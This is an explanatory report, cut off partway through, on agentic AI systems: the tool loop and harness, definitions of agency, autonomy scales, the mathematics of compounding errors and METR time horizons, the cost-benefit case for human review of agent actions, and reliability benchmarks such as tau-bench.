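# Agentic AI Systems: What They Are and How Reliably They Act on Their Own

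## How an agentic system differs from a chat model

An agentic AI system, or AI agent, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses its own next action toward a goal, until it stops or someone stops it. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. With a chat model such as the first version of ChatGPT, a person types, the model answers, and the person takes any action that follows. An agent also produces text, but other software treats part of that text as commands and carries them out. A command might search a database, edit a file, send an email or make a payment.

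Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers, gather research from the web or operate a computer through its screen. A company often uses the same model in its chat product and its agent, so much of the difference lies in what surrounds the model. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat an agent as a combination of the model, the software that connects it to tools, the environment in which it acts, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. They attribute a test result to the whole combination because changing the available commands or the feedback can alter the outcome even when the model stays the same.

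### The loop and the harness

Engineers call the software around the model the harness, or scaffold. A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction until the system stops, and it goes as follows.

1. The harness assembles a block of text for the model. The block holds standing instructions from the deployer (the organisation or person that puts the agent to work), a description of every available tool, and the task.
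2. The model produces an output. This is either ordinary text or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as "look up order" with an order number.
3. The harness checks whether the agent may make that call and, if so, carries it out. The model has no other route to the database or the bank.
4. The harness adds the result, or an error message, to the block of text and sends the whole of it back to the model.
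5. The model produces its next output in light of everything so far: a further call, a question to a person, or a closing answer.
6. The run ends when the model gives a closing answer, when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost, or when a person halts it.

The middle of this cycle may repeat three times or several hundred. The resulting sequence of actions is the agent's trajectory. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers published in December 2024 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stresses the returned results because they are the agent's only check on whether its last action worked.

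*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, describes a benchmark for tool calls. It counts a response as correct only if the model calls the right tools with every argument correct, or makes no call when the task needs none. This standard is strict and sensible, because a refund call that uses the right tool but names the wrong customer order is worse than no call.

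Four parts of the harness matter for the rest of this report: tools, memory, permissions and a stopping rule. Tools are functions in ordinary software, each with a name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments. Their design affects the agent's behaviour more than one might expect. While building a coding agent, Anthropic's engineers found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths once the agent had moved out of its starting folder. After they changed the tool to accept only full paths, the model used it without error. Zhu and Cai point to similar evidence from SWE-agent, an early coding system. Its designers gave the model commands made specifically for finding, editing and testing code, and the system's results depended heavily on which commands they chose.

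An agent's simplest form of memory is the growing text of its conversation. The programmer Willison (2025) explains in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that earlier steps stay in the conversation, so the model can take them into account. Anything that must last beyond the run needs a separate store, which he expects developers to provide as another set of tools for saving and retrieving notes.

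Permissions determine which accounts the agent can read, how much it can spend and which calls need a person's approval. A deployer can write a limit into the standing instructions, such as "never refund more than £100", and the model will usually follow it. A check inside the payment tool is much stronger because it refuses any larger refund, whatever the model outputs. The model may also judge when it has finished, but it can be wrong, so developers commonly add a hard limit on the number of steps.

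### One refund, handled twice

Suppose a customer tells a shop that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The shop refunds faulty goods within 30 days of delivery.

In the first arrangement, a clerk pastes the message into a chat model and asks for a draft reply. The model writes a polite letter that guesses at the refund policy. The clerk finds the order in the shop's records, sees that the kettle cost £40 and arrived 12 days ago, checks that no colleague has already refunded it, corrects the letter, presses the refund button and sends the letter. If the model had invented a 60-day refund period, the mistake would have been in a draft on the clerk's screen.

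In the second arrangement, the message goes straight to an agent. The agent calls the order-lookup tool with the customer's email address and finds two kettle orders, one delivered 12 days ago and one four months ago. It could ask her which one she means, but it picks the recent one as more likely. It searches the policy, finds the clause on faulty goods, compares the dates and calls the refund tool with an order number and the amount, £40. The payment software checks the amount against a £100 limit and pays. The agent receives a confirmation number, writes to the customer and closes the case without a clerk having read any of it.

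The example is ordinary. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in agents, names customer support as one of two especially promising uses of agents among its customers, and lists issuing refunds as one of the actions the software can take.

The following decisions have passed from the clerk to the system:

- whether the message is a refund request at all, or a complaint, or an attempt at fraud;
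- which of the customer's orders it concerns;
- which records to consult, and when to stop consulting them;
- which clause of the policy applies and whether the facts meet it;
- how much to pay, and whether to pay now;
- what to tell the customer;
- whether to close the case or hand it to a person.

People still write the policy, choose the tools and set the £100 ceiling, decisions they make in advance for refunds in general. The agent makes every judgement about this particular kettle, although legal responsibility for those judgements is a separate matter. One of them was the choice between the two orders, which a person might not think of as a decision. The clerk would have known from the dates which order was meant. The agent made an assumption, and the case record shows a clean refund whether or not the assumption was right.

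### Where the word came from

*Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey of the field, reports that mainstream AI researchers gave agents little thought until the mid to late 1980s, and that interest had since surged. A British newspaper had called agent-based computing the likely next breakthrough in software development, and the consultancy Ovum expected an industry worth some $3.5 billion by 2000. The survey describes a kind of agent called a "softbot", or software robot, which acted by issuing Unix commands, such as the one that moves a file, and observed by reading the output of other commands. Coding agents work in much the same way today, but the part that picks the next command has changed. In the 1990s it was usually a planner or a set of rules written by a programmer, and it could not go far beyond the situations the programmer had foreseen.

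ReAct, a method from 2022, had a language model alternate between written reasoning, taking an action and observing the result. Toolformer, which appeared a few months later, trained a model to predict when calling outside software would help and how to use the output. Zhu and Cai trace the present agent loop to these two methods and a third, Reflexion, which let a model use written feedback on its failures. In 2023 OpenAI added function calling to its API for developers, so that a model could return a structured request instead of prose that the developer had to interpret. In late 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

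The word "agentic" spread later than the technique. Shavit and colleagues wrote of "agentic AI systems" in 2023, but the word became common only in 2024, when the computer scientist Andrew Ng helped popularize it. Businesses adopted it quickly. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists a McKinsey report describing agents as the next frontier of generative AI, new autonomous features in Microsoft's business software, and Salesforce's goal of one billion deployed agents by the end of 2025. Some sellers also applied the label to products that had no loop.

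### Four definitions and four systems

Agentic AI has no single accepted definition. Willison collected 211 definitions from readers on Twitter, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. Lassiter and Bent still found no standard definition in September 2026. They think the vagueness does practical harm because researchers compare systems that share little beyond the name, and users misjudge what kind of system they are using. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which people hesitated to give an agent any instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

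In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term, and they offered two notions of agency to prevent this. Under the weak notion, an agent operates without direct intervention, communicates with people or other agents, responds in time to changes around it, and takes the initiative toward goals. The stronger notion adds mental vocabulary such as belief and intention. They take seriously the objection that this vocabulary is mere anthropomorphism, and borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. One can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want current, but the description is useless because we have a simpler mechanical account. They argue that when a system is too complex for a workable mechanical account, talk of beliefs and goals can be useful shorthand.

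In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) reviewed about ten definitions of an agent and proposed their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. For software, the agenda may be one that a designer built in. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then stops until it is called again. A spell checker that someone starts by hand fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects words as a writer types might qualify.

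Anthropic's guide uses "agentic systems" as the broad term and divides them into workflows and agents. In a workflow, models and tools follow paths that a programmer has fixed in code. In an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use.

Many engineers have settled on a shorter definition, which Willison (2025) endorses: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal matters because it supplies a stopping condition. At a conference in June 2025, the engineer Solomon Hykes gave a darker version, "an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop" (Willison, 2025), where LLM means large language model. In Hykes's diagram, solid arrows run between the model and its environment, and only a dotted arrow connects the human.

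The table applies each definition to four systems. The fixed script uses a model to label each incoming email as a refund request, a complaint or something else, and then files the email by label.

| | Thermostat | Fixed script with one model call | Coding agent | Customer-service bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No: it responds, but has no social ability and takes no initiative | No: it takes no initiative | Yes | Yes if it works toward a resolution; doubtful if it only answers |
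| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | No, for the same reasons as the payroll program | Yes | Arguable: its replies shape what the customer types next |
| Anthropic | Neither: it contains no model | A workflow | An agent | A workflow if code fixes the path; an agent if the model chooses it |
| Tools in a loop | No: it contains no model | No: it has no loop | Yes | Only if it calls tools repeatedly toward a goal |

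Franklin and Graesser accept the thermostat as an agent, remarking that strange things happen at the extremes, and Anthropic lists coding among its examples of agents. The other entries are based on the wording of the definitions, and a reader could dispute a few. Only the coding agent meets all four definitions, which may be why it comes up so often in discussions of agents.

Customer-service bots are the case most people meet, and they are hard to classify. Anthropic's guide describes sorting refund requests into a separate process as a workflow, and a support system that looks up orders and issues refunds as an agent. On a simple case, the customer could not tell the two apart. On an unusual case, a workflow follows its fixed path or fails in a way its programmer could have predicted, while an agent works out its own response.

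Companies also use looser definitions. OpenAI's press material of October 2025, which Willison (2025) reproduced, describes an agent as a system that can work independently on behalf of a user. Lassiter and Bent quote a stronger wording, in which agents "independently accomplish tasks". Read literally, that wording counts a system as an agent only if it succeeds, so a system that tries to refund a kettle but pays the wrong person would not be an agent. "Tools in a loop" is a better definition for studying how often agents fail, because it describes a mechanism without specifying how well it works.

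A weakness of this definition is that it doesn't distinguish a model that checks the weather twice before answering from one that manages a company's bank account for a week.

### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's internal agents by risk, traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work to the car industry's levels of driving automation. For agents, it adopts a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

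Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, so each of their five levels is a role for the user. To show that the levels do not depend on the agent's ability, they use one example for all five. The model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) stay the same, and only the user's role changes. The right-hand column below applies the roles to the refund desk, with the clerk as user.

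| Level and role | What the user does | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The clerk runs the case and has the agent fetch the order |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks, and can take over at any time | The agent checks the policy while the clerk writes to the customer |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent runs the case and asks how strict to be about a late claim |
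| 4. Approver | Resolves blockages and signs off consequential actions | The agent does everything, and the clerk clicks "approve" before money leaves |
| 5. Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent pays; the clerk can only watch or shut it down |

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. This definition does not perfectly fit a refund desk, where the customer makes the request, the shop grants the authority, and the clerk supervises. Zhu and Cai distinguish these parties and add the people who bear the consequences without having delegated anything. This distinction is useful wherever an agent deals with the public.

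Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think autonomy alone is not enough to describe an agent. They compare seven definitions of "agent" from computer science and derive four dimensions, each rated from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they adapt its levels from those for self-driving cars. Efficacy is the power to perceive and change an environment, and its rating depends on both how much an agent can change and how consequential the environment is. For example, a minor power over physical objects rates the same as an intermediate power that works only through people. Goal complexity ranges from a single direct aim, through goals that an agent must break into many competing subgoals, to goals it generates for itself. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can handle.

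Each system gets a profile on these scales, based on the authors' judgement rather than measurement. ChatGPT-3.5, which can only converse, gets 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools rates one level higher on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but no higher on generality. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, equals Claude on autonomy but gets 1 for efficacy because its moves affect only the game. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but only 2 for generality. The comparison between ChatGPT and Claude is the most relevant here, but both models are now old, and it does not isolate the effect of tools because Claude 3.5 was also the stronger model.

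The efficacy scale has no category for the environment where most commercial agents work. It classes environments as simulated, mediated (the system influences the world only through people) or physical (the system handles tangible objects). Software that pays a refund directly fits none of these. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel work around this for Claude by calling its environment primarily mediated, with a capacity to act more directly through calls to other software. The categories also don't fit their own example of why efficacy matters, which compares an adviser that recommends trades with one that executes them.

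Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity of the system, while Feng and colleagues treat it as a design decision that a developer can make independently of what the system can do. If a developer adds an "approve" button in front of the refund tool, an agent that used to pay refunds unsupervised drops from level 5 to level 4 on Feng's scale. Its rating on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is less clear. The agent is as capable as before, but the level descriptions refer both to what the system can do and to how much oversight the principal keeps, so one could argue for keeping the rating or lowering it.

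Feng and colleagues do not always keep an agent's level of autonomy separate from its ability. To find the level, they propose running the agent on test tasks with no help, then with approvals only, then with advice, and so on until it reaches a chosen success rate. This procedure measures how much help the agent needs, which depends heavily on its ability. A weak agent built to run entirely alone would fail the first round and receive a lower level, even though its design gives the user no larger role.

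The schemes also classify tools differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count them toward efficacy, while Feng and colleagues count them toward "agency", which they distinguish from autonomy. In their example, a program that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency, whereas an agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has the opposite. Despite their different terms, both papers hold that freedom from supervision and power to affect things can vary separately, and a single scale shows only one of them. Zhu and Cai object that people use "more agentic" to describe a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task or a more consequential environment, though none of these implies the others.

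An agent's autonomy in practice depends on its permissions as well as its model. A refund agent with read-only access to order records can recommend a refund, but a clerk must pay it. With a payment tool and a £50 limit, the same agent can settle small cases alone. If the deployer raises the limit and removes the approval step, it can empty the refund account. A deployer can make all these changes in the harness in an afternoon, and the model's scores on ability tests would stay the same. Permissions also need not match ability, since a deployer can give broad credentials to a weak model.

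Permissions limit what an agent may do without a person, but the model still largely determines how much the agent can do within those limits before it stalls or makes a mistake. Franklin and Graesser noted that "agent" in ordinary speech can mean one who acts or one who acts in place of another with permission, and they based their definition on the first sense. For a system that spends a shop's money, having permission is at least as important as being able to act.

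Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think full autonomy, the top of their scale, is undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its aims are robustly aligned with people's and its abilities are limited. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5, the top of theirs, may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they make exceptions for closed environments and for work so complex that human intervention would make it worse. They also caution that if a level 4 agent needs only a quick click to proceed, its risks may be close to those of an agent that needs no click. This would be easy to miss in a risk scheme built on their levels.

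### Why reliability is a different question for agents

Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely a system behaves, whereas accuracy is the share of tasks it completes correctly on average. For a chat model, the two are often close enough that one figure can stand for both. They differ more for agents, partly because agents take many steps. The kettle refund took a handful of tool calls, but a coding task may take hundreds, each relying on earlier results. If the agent chooses the wrong order at the start, the refund will be wrong even if every later step is correct. Anthropic's guide warns developers about such compounding errors and recommends extensive testing in an isolated environment before release.

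An agent's actions also have real effects. A clerk can throw away a bad draft, but a payment to the wrong person is hard to recover and may be lost, and a file deleted without a backup is gone. An action's potential for damage has little to do with how impressive it looks. Zhu and Cai observe that an elaborate virtual landscape may run inside a simulator that anyone can reset, while one short call to another program may affect a live bank or hospital. Real effects also change how the work has to be checked. A chat model's answer is the product, and a reader can judge it directly. An agent's closing message is only a claim about the product, so the shop has to check the payment records, rather than ask the model, to learn whether the customer got her money.

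An agent's surroundings also change while it works. A developer can put the same question to a chat model a hundred times and compare the answers. This is harder with an agent, because its input depends partly on its own earlier actions and partly on outside events, such as when a website changes its layout, a warehouse system times out, or a colleague refunds the order a minute earlier. Franklin and Graesser gave a simpler example of this dependence on surroundings when they pointed out that a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent when the lights go off. Two runs from the same instruction can diverge at the second step and produce different results, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

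People also review less of what an agent does, which is generally the reason for having one. The clerk with the chat model read every letter because nothing could happen until he did. At Feng's fourth level a person must still approve each payment, but Feng and colleagues expect that disengaged users may do so without much care, and at the fifth level nobody approves payments at all. If a chat model misreads the refund policy one time in fifty, the clerk has one bad draft in fifty to catch. An agent that misreads the policy equally often pays or refuses wrongly in those cases, and the shop finds out when a customer complains or when someone reconciles the accounts.

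## Why errors add up over long tasks

Suppose an agent completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single failed step ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. At 95% per step, it completes a 10-step task about 60% of the time, and at 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

Small differences in the error rate per step therefore have a large effect on long tasks. An agent that improves from 99% to 99.9% success per step gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. What counts as a step is a little arbitrary. In the kettle refund, the agent had a real chance of picking the wrong order, while the tool call to fetch the policy could hardly fail.

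Real agents violate all of these assumptions. They correct some of their errors, their errors cluster, and later steps in a run may be harder or easier than early ones.

### Repaired, shared and inherited errors

An agent reads the result of each action, so it can notice that a command failed and try something else. If it catches and repairs 80% of its errors, a 5% error rate per step becomes an effective 1%, and a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 60%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models were markedly better than an early version of GPT-4 at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating it. They still struggled in environments without clear feedback, where an agent is least likely to notice its errors.

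Repair can also introduce errors. If an agent checking its work wrongly changes 1% of the correct steps, its effective error rate rises from 1% to almost 2%, and its success rate on ten-step tasks drops from 90% to 82%. Even perfect judgement about which steps to fix only postpones the decline, because at an effective error rate of 1%, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time.

When errors cluster in certain tasks, p^n underestimates success on long tasks for a given average step rate. Suppose half of an agent's tasks suit it, with 99% success per step, and the other half do not, with 91%. The average is 95%, but the agent completes ten steps 65% of the time and 100 steps 18% of the time, whereas p^n would give 0.6% for 100 steps. Nearly all of the long successes come from the tasks that suit the agent.

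The same clustering weakens the common remedy of having a second agent check the first. If each agent misses a given problem 5% of the time, both miss it once in 400 cases when their misses are independent, but once in 20 if they misread the same clause in the same way. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and warns engineers against simply multiplying the reliabilities of the parts.

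Some errors cause harm later because they stay in what the agent reads, so a wrong assumption at step 3 is still part of the evidence at step 30. If the refund agent had picked the wrong kettle order, it would have compared the wrong delivery date with the policy and noticed nothing wrong, because the date, price and order number would all have matched one another. Pan and colleagues describe a similar chain in which no single part appears to have failed: a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it.

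An error carried over from an earlier step is harder to repair, and it may make errors more likely in later steps. If the error rate is 1% for the first 50 steps and 2% for the next 50, the chance of completing all 100 steps without an error is 22%, compared with 37% at a steady 1%.

### The half-life model

Timing how long a person takes to do a task is easier than counting its steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, called a hazard rate, for each minute a person would need to do the task.

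If an agent's risk of failure per minute stays constant, its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is 0.5^(t/T), where T is the half-life in minutes. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task therefore has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. A 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

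If an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, the length of task it completes at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the length it completes at rate q. Comparing 80% with 50% success gives a ratio of ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32. For 99% the ratio is about 0.0145, so an agent that completes an hour-long task half the time would complete only a 52-second task 99% of the time. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the length by roughly another factor of ten.

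Ord found that this curve fitted METR's published results about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans did not follow the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would reduce that to about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% for 12 hours, which is the figure for six.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their errors, or that the human curve may mix people of different ability. He did not claim that the rule would hold outside METR's tasks.

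### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page it updates as it tests new models.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, and uses estimates or times from quality checks where it has no reliable timing. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the agent's success against the logarithm of task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The curve is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success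 falls.

A two-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a human takes, and the agent usually needs far less than two hours to complete it. That human is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project, because METR writes tasks that need no prior context. Nearly all the tasks are technical, and software can score them automatically.

### The half-life rule against the measurements

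METR publishes horizons at both 50% and 80%, which allows a direct test of the half-life rule. All three agents below run on Anthropic models.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | over 5 h | 3 h 06 min |

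*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the half-life rule predicts they should be about three times shorter. Ord considered the gap between prediction and measurement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet small enough to be noise, but for Opus 4.5 the prediction is off by more than a factor of three.

The most likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. An agent might have a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. Each task would have a constant hazard, as the rule requires. But for the whole set, the 50% horizon would be 2 hours 36 minutes and the 80% horizon would be 38 minutes, whereas the rule predicts 50 minutes. Hard tasks cause failures even when they are short, which lowers the 80% horizon, while easy tasks keep the success rate up at long durations. METR's description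 of GPT-5 fits this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An 80% horizon is also an unstable estimate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for agents. The 27-minute horizon measured for Opus 4.5 is in that range, where a small change in the success rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

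If mixed difficulty is the explanation, the rule should err in the other direction on long tasks, by predicting too few successes, and figures from real work suggest that it does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's coding agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Under a constant hazard, doubling a task's length squares its success rate, so the predicted rate for tasks of four to eight hours is about 21%. The report's estimate was 35%. In March, the agents succeeded at an estimated 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with a prediction of about 5% for the longer ones. These are the company's own estimates, and the two groups contain different tasks, so staff may have given agents only the longer tasks that suited them.

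*Research acceleration* also reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing certain kinds of code, which is more evidence that the time a task takes a human captures only part of what makes it hard. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks agents can handle in real research are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. It also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

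### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis that used the Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter, k, for how the hazard changes over time. The hazard stays constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower, and rises if k is higher. Every agent had a k below 1, with most near 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37. If this describes what happens within a task, an agent that gets through the early part becomes steadily less likely to fail as it continues.

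The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a very large difference far from it. The table starts from Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and shows how long a task could be at higher success rates.

| Required success | Constant hazard | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93 min | 44 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 13 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 15 seconds |

The declining hazard comes closer to the measured 27 minutes. No one has measured the 99% horizons in the bottom row. METR does not report them because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length METR's logistic curve implies, although both fit the data about equally well. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain", and much useful work needs at least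 99% reliability.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a November preprint, shows that the reanalysis could not establish a declining hazard. A curve like METR's reflects both what happens within a task and how tasks differ. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, falling, constant and rising hazards can all produce the same curve if task difficulty is spread in the right way. Ord himself had raised the problem of mixed difficulty in a 2025 footnote.

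Zhao avoids this problem by using repeated runs. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, so the chance that both runs succeed should equal the success rate for a single two-hour run. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, and the chance that both one-hour runs succeed equals the success rate for a single run shorter than two hours.

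Zhao's main analyses of METR's published data found no clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older data, runs launched at different times gave evidence against a falling or constant hazard for five leading models. That evidence was weaker in the newer data, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed.

Zhao's results depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, including that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty. Compounding errors could produce a rising hazard, but so could tasks that take people longer being disproportionately harder for agents. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths. Ord's original proposal could still hold for individual tasks, but so does his later warning that agents do worse on short tasks than their half-life would suggest.

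### Readings above 16 hours

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little to set an upper limit. METR had already enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Only five of those 31 had times measured from people doing them, and the rest had estimated times. On the new suite, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320 (95% confidence interval 170 to 729).

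The uncertainty grew with the next model, Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task suite as "nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

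The 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and the half-life rule's error may be larger than the table shows. If the true 50% horizon were 30 hours, the rule would give an 80% horizon of nearly ten hours.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on work that calls for judgement. For example, the models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Work that calls for judgement can't be checked automatically,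 so it is hard to give it a success rate for use in any of these formulas.

### When a review pays for itself

A deployer has to decide which actions an agent may take without a person checking them first. The deployer can't decide this from a time horizon, because it counts every failure equally. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the benchmark, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. One difference is that very few are "punishing", meaning that a single mistake seldom does much harm. When an agent handles refunds, a single mistake can cost more than a year of small ones.

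The basic rule compares the loss that a review prevents with what the review costs. Review pays when

catch rate × probability of failure × loss > cost of review.

Suppose a refund agent has a 2% chance of making a £50 error on each refund, a clerk would catch 80% of such errors, and each review costs £2 of the clerk's time. Each review saves an average of 0.8 × 0.02 × £50, or 80p. This is less than the £2 cost, so the shop should let the agent pay refunds without review.

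If there is also a 0.1% chance of a £10,000 error, perhaps because the agent reads an order number as an amount, review prevents a further 0.8 × 0.001 × £10,000, or £8, on average. That brings the total to £8.80. Review is now clearly worth it, although the agent is still right almost 98% of the time. The calculation assumes that the clerk notices the large error as often as the small one, and only experiments on human oversight can test that.

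Reviewing every refund may still be the wrong choice. The £100 limit from the kettle example would stop the £10,000 error at almost no cost, and the remaining small errors would not justify paying a clerk. If the shop sometimes has to make larger refunds, it can send only those to a person. If one refund in 20 is above the limit, review costs an average of 10p per refund and still prevents the same £8 of loss.

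In a run of 50 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one serious error is nearly 5%. Reviewing the finished run takes less work than reviewing each action, and it works well for a draft report or unreleased code changes. It helps much less when a payment has already left the account. A deployer should also treat the rule as a minimum where one loss could close the business, because an average doesn't show that possibility.

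The rule is simple to apply once the numbers are known, but the rates of rare errors are very hard to measure. In the refund example, review is worthwhile when the chance of the £10,000 error is above 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below that threshold, the shop would need about 20,000 refunds in a row without such an error. This assumes that the refunds are independent. If the error appears only when a supplier changes its invoice format, 20,000 refunds under the old format are no evidence about the new one.

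Records of past incidents rarely include how many tasks the agents attempted, so Pan and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates from them and want registries to record task-hours or tool calls as well. To measure step error rates and recovery rates, researchers need to score each action, or plant an error and see whether the agent recovers. Zhao cites a few controlled experiments that score errors step by step, but a rate from one set of tasks may not hold for another, such as handling refunds. The size of a loss depends mostly on the deployer's business. The same wrong £40 refund could cost one shop £40 and make another lose a customer who spent thousands a year.

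## Controlled tests of agent reliability

An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time, so a test of reliability has to repeat the same task several times and count the successes. τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024, does this with simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop. A simulated customer has a history and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight, and the agent can read and change a database under policy rules. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the correct state, regardless of what the agent writes in its closing message.

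### Any of k, or all of k

Yao and colleagues scored agents by pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs at the same task. The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, pass^k is p^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark averages these over its tasks. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, except on tasks where the agent always succeeds or always fails.

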